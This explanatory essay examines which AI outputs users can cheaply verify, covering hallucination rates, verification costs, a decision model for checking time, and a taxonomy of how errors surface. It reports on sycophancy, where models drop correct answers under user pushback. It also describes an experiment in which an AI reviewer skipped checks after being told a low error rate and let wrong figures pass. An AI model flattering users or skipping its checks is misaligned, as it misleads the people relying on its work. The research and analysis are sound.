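# Which AI outputs users can cheaply check, and what that means for safe deployment

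## What it means to check an AI answer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give wrong answers. Users can check some answers in seconds, but others require an expert or a long wait, and some errors come to light only after they have done harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of more than 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic, in which the most frequent concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its output.

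Suppose a host cooking for a visiting Hungarian colleague asks a chatbot for a lentil stew recipe, a short welcome note in Hungarian, and a sentence about the guest's career to use in a toast. All three arrive within seconds, in the same confident tone. The host can taste the stew before serving it, which will reveal too much salt but not an allergen. The host cannot read the note, but the guest can, and will notice any blunder in it at the table. The sentence for the toast gives the title and year of the guest's doctoral thesis, and the host has nothing at hand to show whether they are correct. The host could check a university catalogue or ask the guest, but may well do neither before reading the sentence out.

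### Why fluent text can be false

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and it learns best the patterns that recur there. Grammar, spelling and the tone of a toast recur often. The title of one person's thesis may appear once or not at all, but the model can still complete a sentence that calls for it, because a false title fits the grammar as well as the true one. The result is a fabrication, which is a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the model's sources. Many writers call it a hallucination.

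*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a simplified setting, that a model trained only to predict the next word should hallucinate even if its training text has no errors. Its hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result draws on an old statistical estimate, in which the number of facts seen only once is a good guide to how many never appeared at all. A model can only guess at those missing facts. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times.

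Later training and web search lower the rate. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes abstains. This gives developers a reason to keep the one that guesses.

Something close to the host's toast happened in May 2025, when the same researchers asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbots gave three different titles and three different years, all of them wrong. One placed the degree at Carnegie Mellon, one at Harvard and one at MIT. The titles, such as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", were all plausible for a machine-learning researcher.

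Readers have long used style as a rough sign of knowledge, since it took some learning to write like an expert. Language models made that sign unreliable almost at once. Soon after ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, received thousands of wrong answers generated by it. They were in the right style, so experts had to vet them one by one before the site could take them down. Within a week, the site banned ChatGPT answers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the episode that December in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

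### What counts as a check

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether an output is correct by using evidence other than the model's own assurance. That evidence comes from ground truth, which is the fact, source, test result or expert judgment that someone compares the output with. For the Hungarian note, ground truth is the judgment of a person who reads Hungarian; for the toast, it is the entry in the university's catalogue. Getting to ground truth takes time, skill and access, and how much it takes varies from person to person. Several common habits feel like checking but don't compare the output with ground truth.

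The most natural check is to ask the model whether it is sure, but the reply comes from the same process as the first answer. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the training that makes models helpful also makes them tend to agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy. A user who expresses doubt can therefore lead a model to abandon a correct answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate when users pushed back. Researchers at the University of Arizona also saw seven models give in to misinformed arguments, according to University of Arizona News. When a model withdraws an answer under questioning, the user therefore learns very little about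 whether the answer was wrong.

Repeating the question in a fresh conversation is somewhat better. If a chatbot gives three different birthdays for one person, the user knows without opening any source that at least two are false. Agreement proves much less, because a model can make the same mistake each time. Kalai and colleagues tested an automatic version on four leading 2025 models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and withheld the answer if they were not. The procedure reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also withheld some right answers and let some wrong ones through.

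A citation shows the user where to check a claim, though it can look like proof that the claim has already been checked. Since late 2022, courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for filings that cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Models seem to be inventing references less often. Stanford researchers tested twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known quirks of language models and found that the newest almost never make up references, according to a Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more").

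An AI answer can also cite a real source that does not support its claim. Commercial legal research tools look up documents before they answer, and some vendors advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites one preregistered evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In October 2026, a federal court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking propositions from one of these tools without confirming them.

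A source can also exist and support the claim but be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions first unaided and then with one superseded document. On its own, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly. With the old document, it abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. A user who checked the new answer against that document would have found that the two matched.

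### One answer and the average

The third habit is to rely on the developer's test score. This score can indicate the model's error rate, which is the share of its outputs on a kind of task that contain an error that matters. If a model mistranslates 3 notes in 100 badly enough to embarrass the sender, its error rate on notes is 3%. The host can use that figure to decide whether to look for a Hungarian speaker, but not to determine whether tonight's note contains such an error.

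Published scores often omit the error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. When the newer model gave an answer, it was right a little under half the time, compared with about a quarter for o4-mini. A user therefore has more reason to trust an answer from the newer model, even though its accuracy score is slightly lower.

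An average also combines questions of very different difficulty. Suppose a test has 90 questions about famous people, of which a model misses one, and 10 about obscure people, of which it misses five. The model scores 94% overall but gets only half the questions right about people like an obscure engineer from Hungary. Real models show a similar pattern. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined how well models attribute academic papers to their authors and found more false attributions for papers with few citations. The link was stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 than in the older GPT-4o, because the newer models had improved mostly on well-known papers.

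AI outputs can also vary from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues study this in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making purchases. They propose a measure of consistency that does not depend on how good the agent is. Each task is run several times and scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time over a hundred tasks. One always completes the same fifty and always fails the rest, so *p* is 1 or 0 and every task scores 1. The other is as likely to fail as to succeed at each task, so *p* is ½ and every task scores 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check the second every time. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

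Chatbots show the same unevenness on ordinary questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but others presented old figures or policies as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases, the answers were plainly inconsistent from one occasion to another. Full Fact could see this because it repeated its questions daily, but most people ask only once.

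### Relying too much and too little

Users who do not check an AI's output, or check it badly, can make two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as when the host toasts a thesis the guest never wrote. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one, as when the host deletes a correct Hungarian sentence because one of its words looks too long. Warnings about AI mostly concern overreliance, but a user who distrusts every output loses the benefit of the correct ones.

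Automation bias is an older term, from research on pilots and medical staff. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, takes its definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's signal instead of looking themselves. This leads to two forms of error, and an ordinary spell-checker can produce both. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the host types "form" for "from", the software does not underline it, and the host sends the message without rereading it. In an error of commission, the person follows bad advice, as when the software proposes changing the guest's surname into a common English word and the host accepts. Later sections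 cover experiments on how often people make such errors and whether training protects them.

### Where the idea comes from

Since the first days of ChatGPT, people have asked which tasks suit a system that cannot be trusted in general. In the same AI Snake Oil post of December 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against using the chatbot for education or health questions because "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". They then named three kinds of task for which language models could still be extremely useful.

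In the first kind of task, the user can easily check the answer. Their example was debugging a program, since confirming a bug is generally easy once someone has pointed it out. They were more hesitant about having a model write new code, because checking it might take longer than writing it by hand. The second kind covers work where truth is irrelevant, such as fiction. The third covers tasks for which part of the training data acts as a source of truth. Their example was translation, which a model can learn from the many web pages that exist in more than one language.

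The person who most needs a translation can't check it, so for them translation doesn't belong to the first kind. The host, for example, has some reason to trust the Hungarian note, because models translate well, but can't tell whether this one is right. Debugging suggestions in 2022 were often wrong, but this did little damage because the programmer could see that they were wrong. So the post already treated reliability and checkability as separate grounds for using a model, and health questions offered neither.

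The three kinds sort tasks by more than one principle. One is whether the training data contain a source of truth, which depends on the model and the subject. Another is whether the answer is easy to check, which also depends on the user. For example, a host who grew up in Budapest would check the note at a glance.

The post's description of the technology is out of date. It expressed doubt that people would soon use chatbots in their everyday lives, and noted that models were far from able to write a novel. By November 2026 a leading model could work on a single loosely defined problem for days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judged the model's result at least as good as a professional's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable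 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

An output's length affects some checks far more than others. A proof-checking program can accept or reject a formal proof of any length. Anthropic advertises that its model can produce financial reports that might take a person a week to prepare, but no such program exists for those, so somebody has to go through the figures, assumptions and sources. Anthropic also says the model tests its own work along the way, which helps if the user can see the tests and rerun them. Otherwise, the user has to trust the model's statement that everything passed.

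## What a check costs and when it is worth making

Checking an AI answer often takes far longer than the model took to write it. Lijo (2026) reports in *Counting the Bandages* that for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished attempt. An expert who reviews every AI draft can therefore work at most about 3.7 times as fast as before, even if the drafts arrive instantly and never need correcting.

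An output's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes a researcher days to investigate. A long summary of familiar material, by contrast, may be easy to assess. Much of the time goes into working out what there is to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) lists steps in checking a scientific paper, such as finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and confirming that the evidence supports the claims.

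Checking an output can require more than time. Checking the Hungarian note also takes language skill, and checking the thesis title takes access to ground truth. A friend who reads Hungarian could check the note, but a reply tomorrow would be too late to be useful if the dinner is tonight.

Some checks are also risky, because they involve using the output to see what happens. Tasting the stew risks only a bad mouthful, but serving it to find out whether a guest is allergic to something in it could harm the guest.

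A quick, safe check can still miss most possible errors, so its speed and safety matter little unless we know what share of them it would catch. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on financial documents and ran several layers of automatic checks on the results, including one that recomputed every statistic with separate code. The checks caught two faults in the calculations. They missed a mistake in the answer key that caused two models' correct answers to be marked wrong and made a third model look perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja found the mistake only because a result looked implausible.

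### One output, many costs

The guest can read the note and the host can't, so the effort needed to check an output depends on the person as well as the output. Celik and Al-Hashimi make the same point about research, where an expert may assess in minutes a claim that takes a novice days. Each person who checks also repeats the work. If a hundred people receive the same answer without a source, all hundred have to find one.

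How hard an answer is to check also depends on where the user lives. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. They note that unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and a shortage of local reference sources all make checking harder. A user with fast broadband can open five web pages to confirm a date with little effort, while someone on a weak mobile signal waits for each page and pays for the data.

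About 85% of the respondents said they cross-checked AI answers, most often with Google. Among those who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. Among those who complained of slow loading or weak signal, 80.7% said they checked, compared with 87.2% of the others. This second difference could be due to chance, but Oyemike and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: checking online requires the same poor connection.

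The survey relied on self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Its respondents were mostly young, well-educated users recruited through social media and professional networks. Users with worse internet connections or less schooling probably need more time and effort to check an output than these respondents did.

### When a check pays

Lijo sets the cost of checking against the harm it prevents, in a model that measures everything in minutes. It uses five quantities:

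- *q* is the model's error rate.
- *V* is the time the user spends checking.
- *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes this user to find an error that is there. It is small for an expert with the source open and very large for someone who can't read the language.
- *R* is the time needed to repair an error once the user has found it.
- *c* is the error cost, or the time that an escaped error costs later, whoever bears it.

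The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), a formula from the US Navy's search theory of the 1940s. If *κ* is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Each further five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors, and so fewer errors than the five minutes before.

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the user spends *R* minutes on a repair instead of losing *c* minutes to the later harm. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/*κ*, so it saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes on average. That is more than the minute spent only if *q* is greater than *κ*/(*c* − *R*), a threshold Lijo calls *q*†. If *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and an escaped error takes ten hours to undo (so *c* is 600), the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Checking is then worthwhile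 only if the model errs more often than that.

The same reasoning shows when to stop. After *V* minutes without a find, the user has less and less to gain from going on. Across many drafts, the share that still contain an undetected error has fallen from *q* to *q* × exp(−*V*/*κ*). Once this share reaches *q*†, another minute saves only a minute. The best checking time is therefore

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†),

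where ln is the natural logarithm. At an error rate of 5%, it is about 8.9 minutes.

Without a check, the expected harm at that error rate is 5% of 600 minutes, or 30 minutes per draft. With the best check, the time spent checking and repairing plus the remaining harm comes to about 14 minutes, so the check saves about 16. The formula leaves out time spent before the search begins, so a user who needs 20 minutes to get access to the source would do better to skip the check.

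### Why a better model may not reduce escaped errors

For any model whose error rate is above the threshold, a user who follows this rule stops checking at the same remaining risk, and the share of outputs with an escaped error is *q*†. The table applies Lijo's formula to five error rates, first with the example's 5-minute *κ* and then with a check that finds errors five times as fast.

| Model's error rate | Best checking time, *κ* = 5 | Escaped errors | Best checking time, *κ* = 1 | Escaped errors |
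|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 4.1 min | 0.17% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 3.4 min | 0.17% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 2.5 min | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 1.8 min | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 1.1 min | 0.17% |

Replacing a model that errs on 10% of drafts with one that errs on 2% saves the user eight minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors get through. A better model lets fewer errors through only when its error rate falls below 0.85% and the user stops checking altogether. A faster way of finding errors reduces the number that get through at every error rate in the table. At 1%, it also leads the user to check for longer, because a check that was barely worth making is now well worth it.

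In Ahuja's tests of AI tools on financial documents, requiring the tools to cite a passage and state their confidence made them slightly less accurate but much quicker to review. Accuracy was 96.2% with bare answers and 94.8% with the added requirements. A reviewer who started with the least confident answers could skip about half of the answers, and in 17 of 20 set-ups the remaining errors affected no more than 1% of items. With bare answers, the reviewer had no way to choose what to skip and had to read everything. The method works only if stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and it was almost useless for this when the tools summarised real company filings.

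Lijo's result also depends on simplifying assumptions: each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and the user knows the error rate and decides in advance how long to look. If the user instead stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.60% when the model errs on 30% of drafts and 0.84% when it errs on 2%, so slightly more errors escape with the better model. With differently shaped search curves, the rule for checking time no longer holds and the escape rate is not constant.

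A more serious problem with the search formula is that it implies a long enough check will find any error. Tasting will never reveal an allergen, however long the host continues. Suppose one in five errors is impossible to find by checking. At a 10% error rate, 2% of outputs then contain an error the user can't find, and the user misses errors in about 2.85% of outputs in total. Halving the model's error rate lowers that total to 1.85%, so a better model does protect users against errors their checks can't find.

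People may also notice a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, whereas the model holds *κ* constant. The evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons and found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but were more reluctant to report one. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. If people read AI drafts in the same way, they would miss a larger share of the errors as the AI improved.

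### When someone else bears the harm

In the example so far, the user counts all 600 minutes of harm. Now suppose the user bears only 60 of them, and clients or colleagues bear the other 540. The user's own threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. A user who correctly believes that the model errs on 5% of drafts does best by not checking at all, although a check of about nine minutes would be worth making if the user counted all the harm. Skipping that check saves the user about 7 minutes per draft but leaves everyone together, including the user, about 16 minutes worse off. It also raises the share of drafts with an escaped error from 0.85% to 5%.

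Office workers already report harm of this kind. In a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received sloppy AI-made work, or "workslop", in the past month (Fortune, 2025). Recipients said each instance took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). These are estimates by people who resented the work they received. But in Lijo's model, a sender who loses none of that time has no reason to check anything, whatever the error rate.

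An employer can lose from the same gap even when the AI improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. One such worker is bad at spotting AI errors and spends 2 units of effort doing the task by hand. By delegating without a check, this worker loses 1.4 units from the lower success rate but saves the 2 units of effort, so the worker delegates. The employer ends up 2 units worse off.

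If the AI had succeeded only 55% of the time, delegating would have cost the worker 2.8 units, and the worker would have kept doing the task by hand. Raising the AI's success rate from 55% to 65% therefore lowers the success rate of the finished work from 75% to 65%. Workers who are good at finding AI errors, however, can delegate, check and do better than before. Huang and colleagues find that an employer who can observe checking can reward it directly, so more workers check and AI makes the work worse in fewer cases.

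Courts sometimes shift the cost back to the person who didn't check. A New York federal judge ordered an attorney who had filed false AI-generated citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A penalty matters only in proportion to the chance of incurring it. For the user who bears 60 minutes, a penalty worth 500 minutes that follows one escaped error in ten adds 50 minutes to the expected loss. That lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%, which is just low enough to make a check worth considering.

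### Trusting a model too much

Users seldom know a model's true error rate. If a user believes it is *m* times lower than it is, but still checks a little, the user loses *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft in Lijo's model. Suppose a model errs on 10% of drafts and the user believes it errs on 1%. The user checks each draft for less than a minute instead of twelve, but ten times as many errors escape. When the harm from those errors is counted in minutes, it exceeds the time saved by 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate than to underestimate. Lijo also tried other search curves, and too much trust did not make the work slower or more accurate in any of the 12 comparisons.

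To justify not checking, a user needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. A model that erred on 0.85% of drafts would still have about a 5% chance of producing 352 in a row without an error. A user would therefore need to audit about 352 drafts on the same kind of task, and find no errors, to show with 95% confidence that checking is no longer worthwhile. The number of drafts needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so it grows as higher stakes lower the threshold. Few individual users will ever audit that many drafts, though a developer or a large employer could.

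Studies of people at work show that time saved with AI can hide errors. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR. But consultants in a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked faster with it, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the tool saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer later in less than about 47 minutes of work. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check because a wrong answer in the experiment harmed nobody. The published data can't separate the two explanations.

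Lijo separated them in an experiment with AI reviewers. One model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures for three companies. Some briefs had one planted error. The model could look up lines in the original company statements one at a time, and nine lookups covered all nine figures. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

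When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. This gave up some protection that would have taken little effort, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer model 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs, three-quarters of those with an error, went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors. A warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer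 noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

The experiment tested one AI model, which was told the costs, and no people. It also couldn't test the prediction that escaped errors stay constant as models improve, because nine lookups always found the error. People rarely know the exact costs of their mistakes, but Vasconcelos and colleagues have shown in experiments that people also weigh the effort of a check against what is at stake.

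## Classes of task by how an error comes to light

### Why checking can be easier than doing

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute or two. The reader checks that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Solving the same puzzle may take an hour, because the solver has to try digits and erase some of them. The AI researcher Jason Wei discusses this gap between checking and doing in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025).

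Some answers are quick to check only if they come with extra material, called a certificate. Suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once, which is a graph colouring problem. There are 3⁴⁰ ways to assign the slots, or about 12 billion billion. A chatbot's bare statement that three slots are enough gives the school nothing to check. If the chatbot also supplies a timetable as a certificate, a clerk can check whether any two exams that share a pupil are in the same slot.

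The opposite answer, that three slots are too few, is often harder to support than the claim that three are enough, which a single working timetable proves. Sometimes there is a short proof, such as four exams that each share a pupil with the other three. But three slots can be too few even without such a group, and the school may then need evidence that rules out every possible timetable.

The mathematical consultant John D. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that courses on differential equations often teach techniques without explaining why they work. This does little harm, because students can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Cook argues that generative AI's unreliability is likewise acceptable if checking a solution is far easier than producing one.

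Wei is mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, since a developer can have the model attempt the task many times and reward the attempts that pass. He lists five conditions that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
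- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

A user checking a single answer has little need to run many checks at once or rank solutions, but the other three conditions matter to users as well as developers.

A task can meet all these conditions in training and still be hard for a user to check. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. For example, an answer key lets anyone mark a competition maths problem. The developer has the key during training, but a user with a new question does not. If Wei's law holds, AI should improve fastest on work that is easy to check, so a growing share of its remaining errors will probably be in work that is hard to check.

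### When checking is harder than doing

In another of Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet, such as Wei's "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes one sentence to propose, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of writing news-style articles with the cost of checking them. They had seven AI models write deliberate misinformation on 60 topics, then had an AI agent search the web and check the claims. Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok-4.1-Fast, and passed 100 only for the two cheapest models.

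Most of that range comes from differences in the cost of writing. An article by Gemini cost about 33 times as much to write as one by Grok, while checking an article cost about 15 to 22 cents. A cheaper writing model can therefore raise the ratio even if its articles are no harder to check. The checking figures cover only the cost of an AI agent's attempt to check an article, whether or not it reaches a verdict. At $30 an hour, 18 cents pays for about 21 seconds of a person's work, so a human check would cost far more.

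Some of the articles cited real institutions for claims that the agent could not settle without an expert or private data. When the models invented articles from scratch, they tended to combine real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented people. Checking only that the institution existed would not have shown a reader that the article was invented.

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether checking is generally easier than doing the work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher, the view that checking is generally easy. Wentworth thinks checking is hard even for the things in his house. If he researched his keyboard or fridge in depth, he says, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would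 have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

One commenter replied that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features they had missed. Buyers also have little time, and a fridge can be worth buying even if a long investigation would find a better one. This reply works for ordinary purchases, where a hidden fault usually does little harm. It is weaker when a single hidden fault can do serious harm, as in Wentworth's example of an app builder who has to make sure a large block of code from a contractor has no security holes.

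Another commenter observed that people can limit what they produce to what they understand, but reviewers have to check whatever they are given. A good reviewer will send back code that is too hard to follow, but that doesn't help with errors in code the reviewer wrongly thinks they understand.

How hard an output is to check can depend on what the producer hands over with it. Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers, which anyone with a computer can do, and sends only the product, claiming that it has exactly two prime factors. The recipient would have to find those factors to check the claim. For very large numbers, this is so difficult that internet security depends on it, as Cook notes in an earlier post. If the sender includes the two primes, the recipient's computer can check the claim almost instantly. Wentworth's fridge is harder to check because he can't state exactly what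 would make one fridge the best for him, and no accompanying proof can help until he knows what it should prove.

### Six ways an error comes to light

Comparing the effort of checking with the effort of doing is little use to the host with the Hungarian note, who can do neither. It is more useful to ask how an error would come to light. There are six main ways:

- *Inspection.* The user can see the error by looking at the output. For example, a recipe lists lentils but never says when to add them.
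- *Harmless test.* The user can try the output and lose little if it fails. A cook can taste a spoonful of stew, and an office worker can run a new program on a copy of a file.
- *Look-up.* The user can reach a source that settles the matter, such as the university catalogue for the thesis title.
- *Outside skill.* The error is visible in the output, but only to someone with a skill the user lacks. A Hungarian speaker would see the blunder in the note.
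- *Late discovery.* The error shows only after the user has acted on the output, and often through the harm it does.
- *No settled answer.* No record that anyone can reach, and no standard that people agree on, shows whether the output is right.

Many errors can come to light in more than one way. If nobody who reads Hungarian sees the note before dinner, the guest will discover the mistake at the table. This scheme classifies an error by the first method on the list that the user could use to find it before acting. An error counts as late discovery only if the user has no such method but events will eventually reveal it.

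The order of the classes doesn't reflect how long checking takes. Looking up a thesis title may take a minute, whereas finding every repeated paragraph in a 400-page manual takes days, though it requires only reading. Readers also miss many plausible errors on inspection. In Cook's example from *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, a model might give Chicago as the capital of Illinois but wouldn't give Seattle. The capital is Springfield, and a reader who doesn't know this would probably find nothing odd about Chicago.

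Whether a harmless test can catch an error or the error is discovered late depends on how realistic the test has to be. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between safe tests and direct ones. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe, but the drug may behave differently in a patient. Giving it to the patient is a direct test, but a failure may kill the patient. Investment advice has the same problem in a milder form. A user can safely test an AI's trading strategy with pretend money, but pretend trades don't move prices as large real ones can, so a strategy that passes may still lose money in real use.

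An error can also come to light harmlessly, but too late to help. A company can check a forecast of next year's sales once that year is over. It will then know how far to trust the next forecast, but it will already have ordered its stock.

A question may have no settled answer because evidence is missing or because there is no standard for judging answers. An account of a private conversation between two people who have since died is true or false, but there may be no evidence left to show which. People can read the same poem and disagree about whether it is beautiful without any of them being mistaken. A false account of the conversation can damage someone's reputation, so a user shouldn't treat it as a matter of taste just because nobody can disprove it.

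As described earlier, users cannot catch errors that appear only late or never, however long they check, so they may do better not to rely on the output at all.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have long sorted goods and services in a similar way. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it.

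*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives two definitions of credence goods. Under the first, buyers can see how well the good works but not whether it was what they needed. After a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car runs but not whether it needed a new engine. Under the second, the quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, as with organic food or tuna from boats that protect dolphins.

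AI services can raise both problems. Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks an AI to fix a slow website, and the AI rewrites the whole site. The site is now fast, but the owner can't tell whether changing one line would have been enough, or whether the new code stores customers' card numbers safely. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats medical, financial and other expert services that use generative AI as markets for credence goods.

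Search goods correspond roughly to inspection and look-up, and credence goods to outside skill and no settled answer. Experience goods cover both harmless tests and much of late discovery. The economists' term includes both a disappointing bottle of wine and a dish that puts a guest in hospital, because the buyer learns about both by consuming them. A user deciding whether to try an AI's advice needs to distinguish errors that are harmless to discover this way from those that are not.

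Research on credence goods also shows that what customers can check depends on their own skill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. Any customer can then see that the mechanic replaced something, but only a customer who can tell a worn part from a sound one learns whether the repair was necessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that people who can judge a treatment receive fewer unnecessary ones, though doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways.

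In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues tested whether buyers benefit from seeing what they received. Participants playing sellers learned whether a buyer needed a high-quality or a low-quality service, then chose which to provide and what to charge. In some versions, the buyer could see which service the seller had provided but not which one had been necessary. This had little effect, although in theory it should have been enough to make the market efficient. Requiring sellers to provide a service good enough for the buyer's needs worked much better.

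Even with a complete list of the changes to the website, the shop owner could be in a similar position, able to see what the AI did but not whether it was right. The experiment only partly supports this comparison, because its sellers could profit from cheating, whereas an AI can make a mistake that benefits nobody.

### One output, several properties

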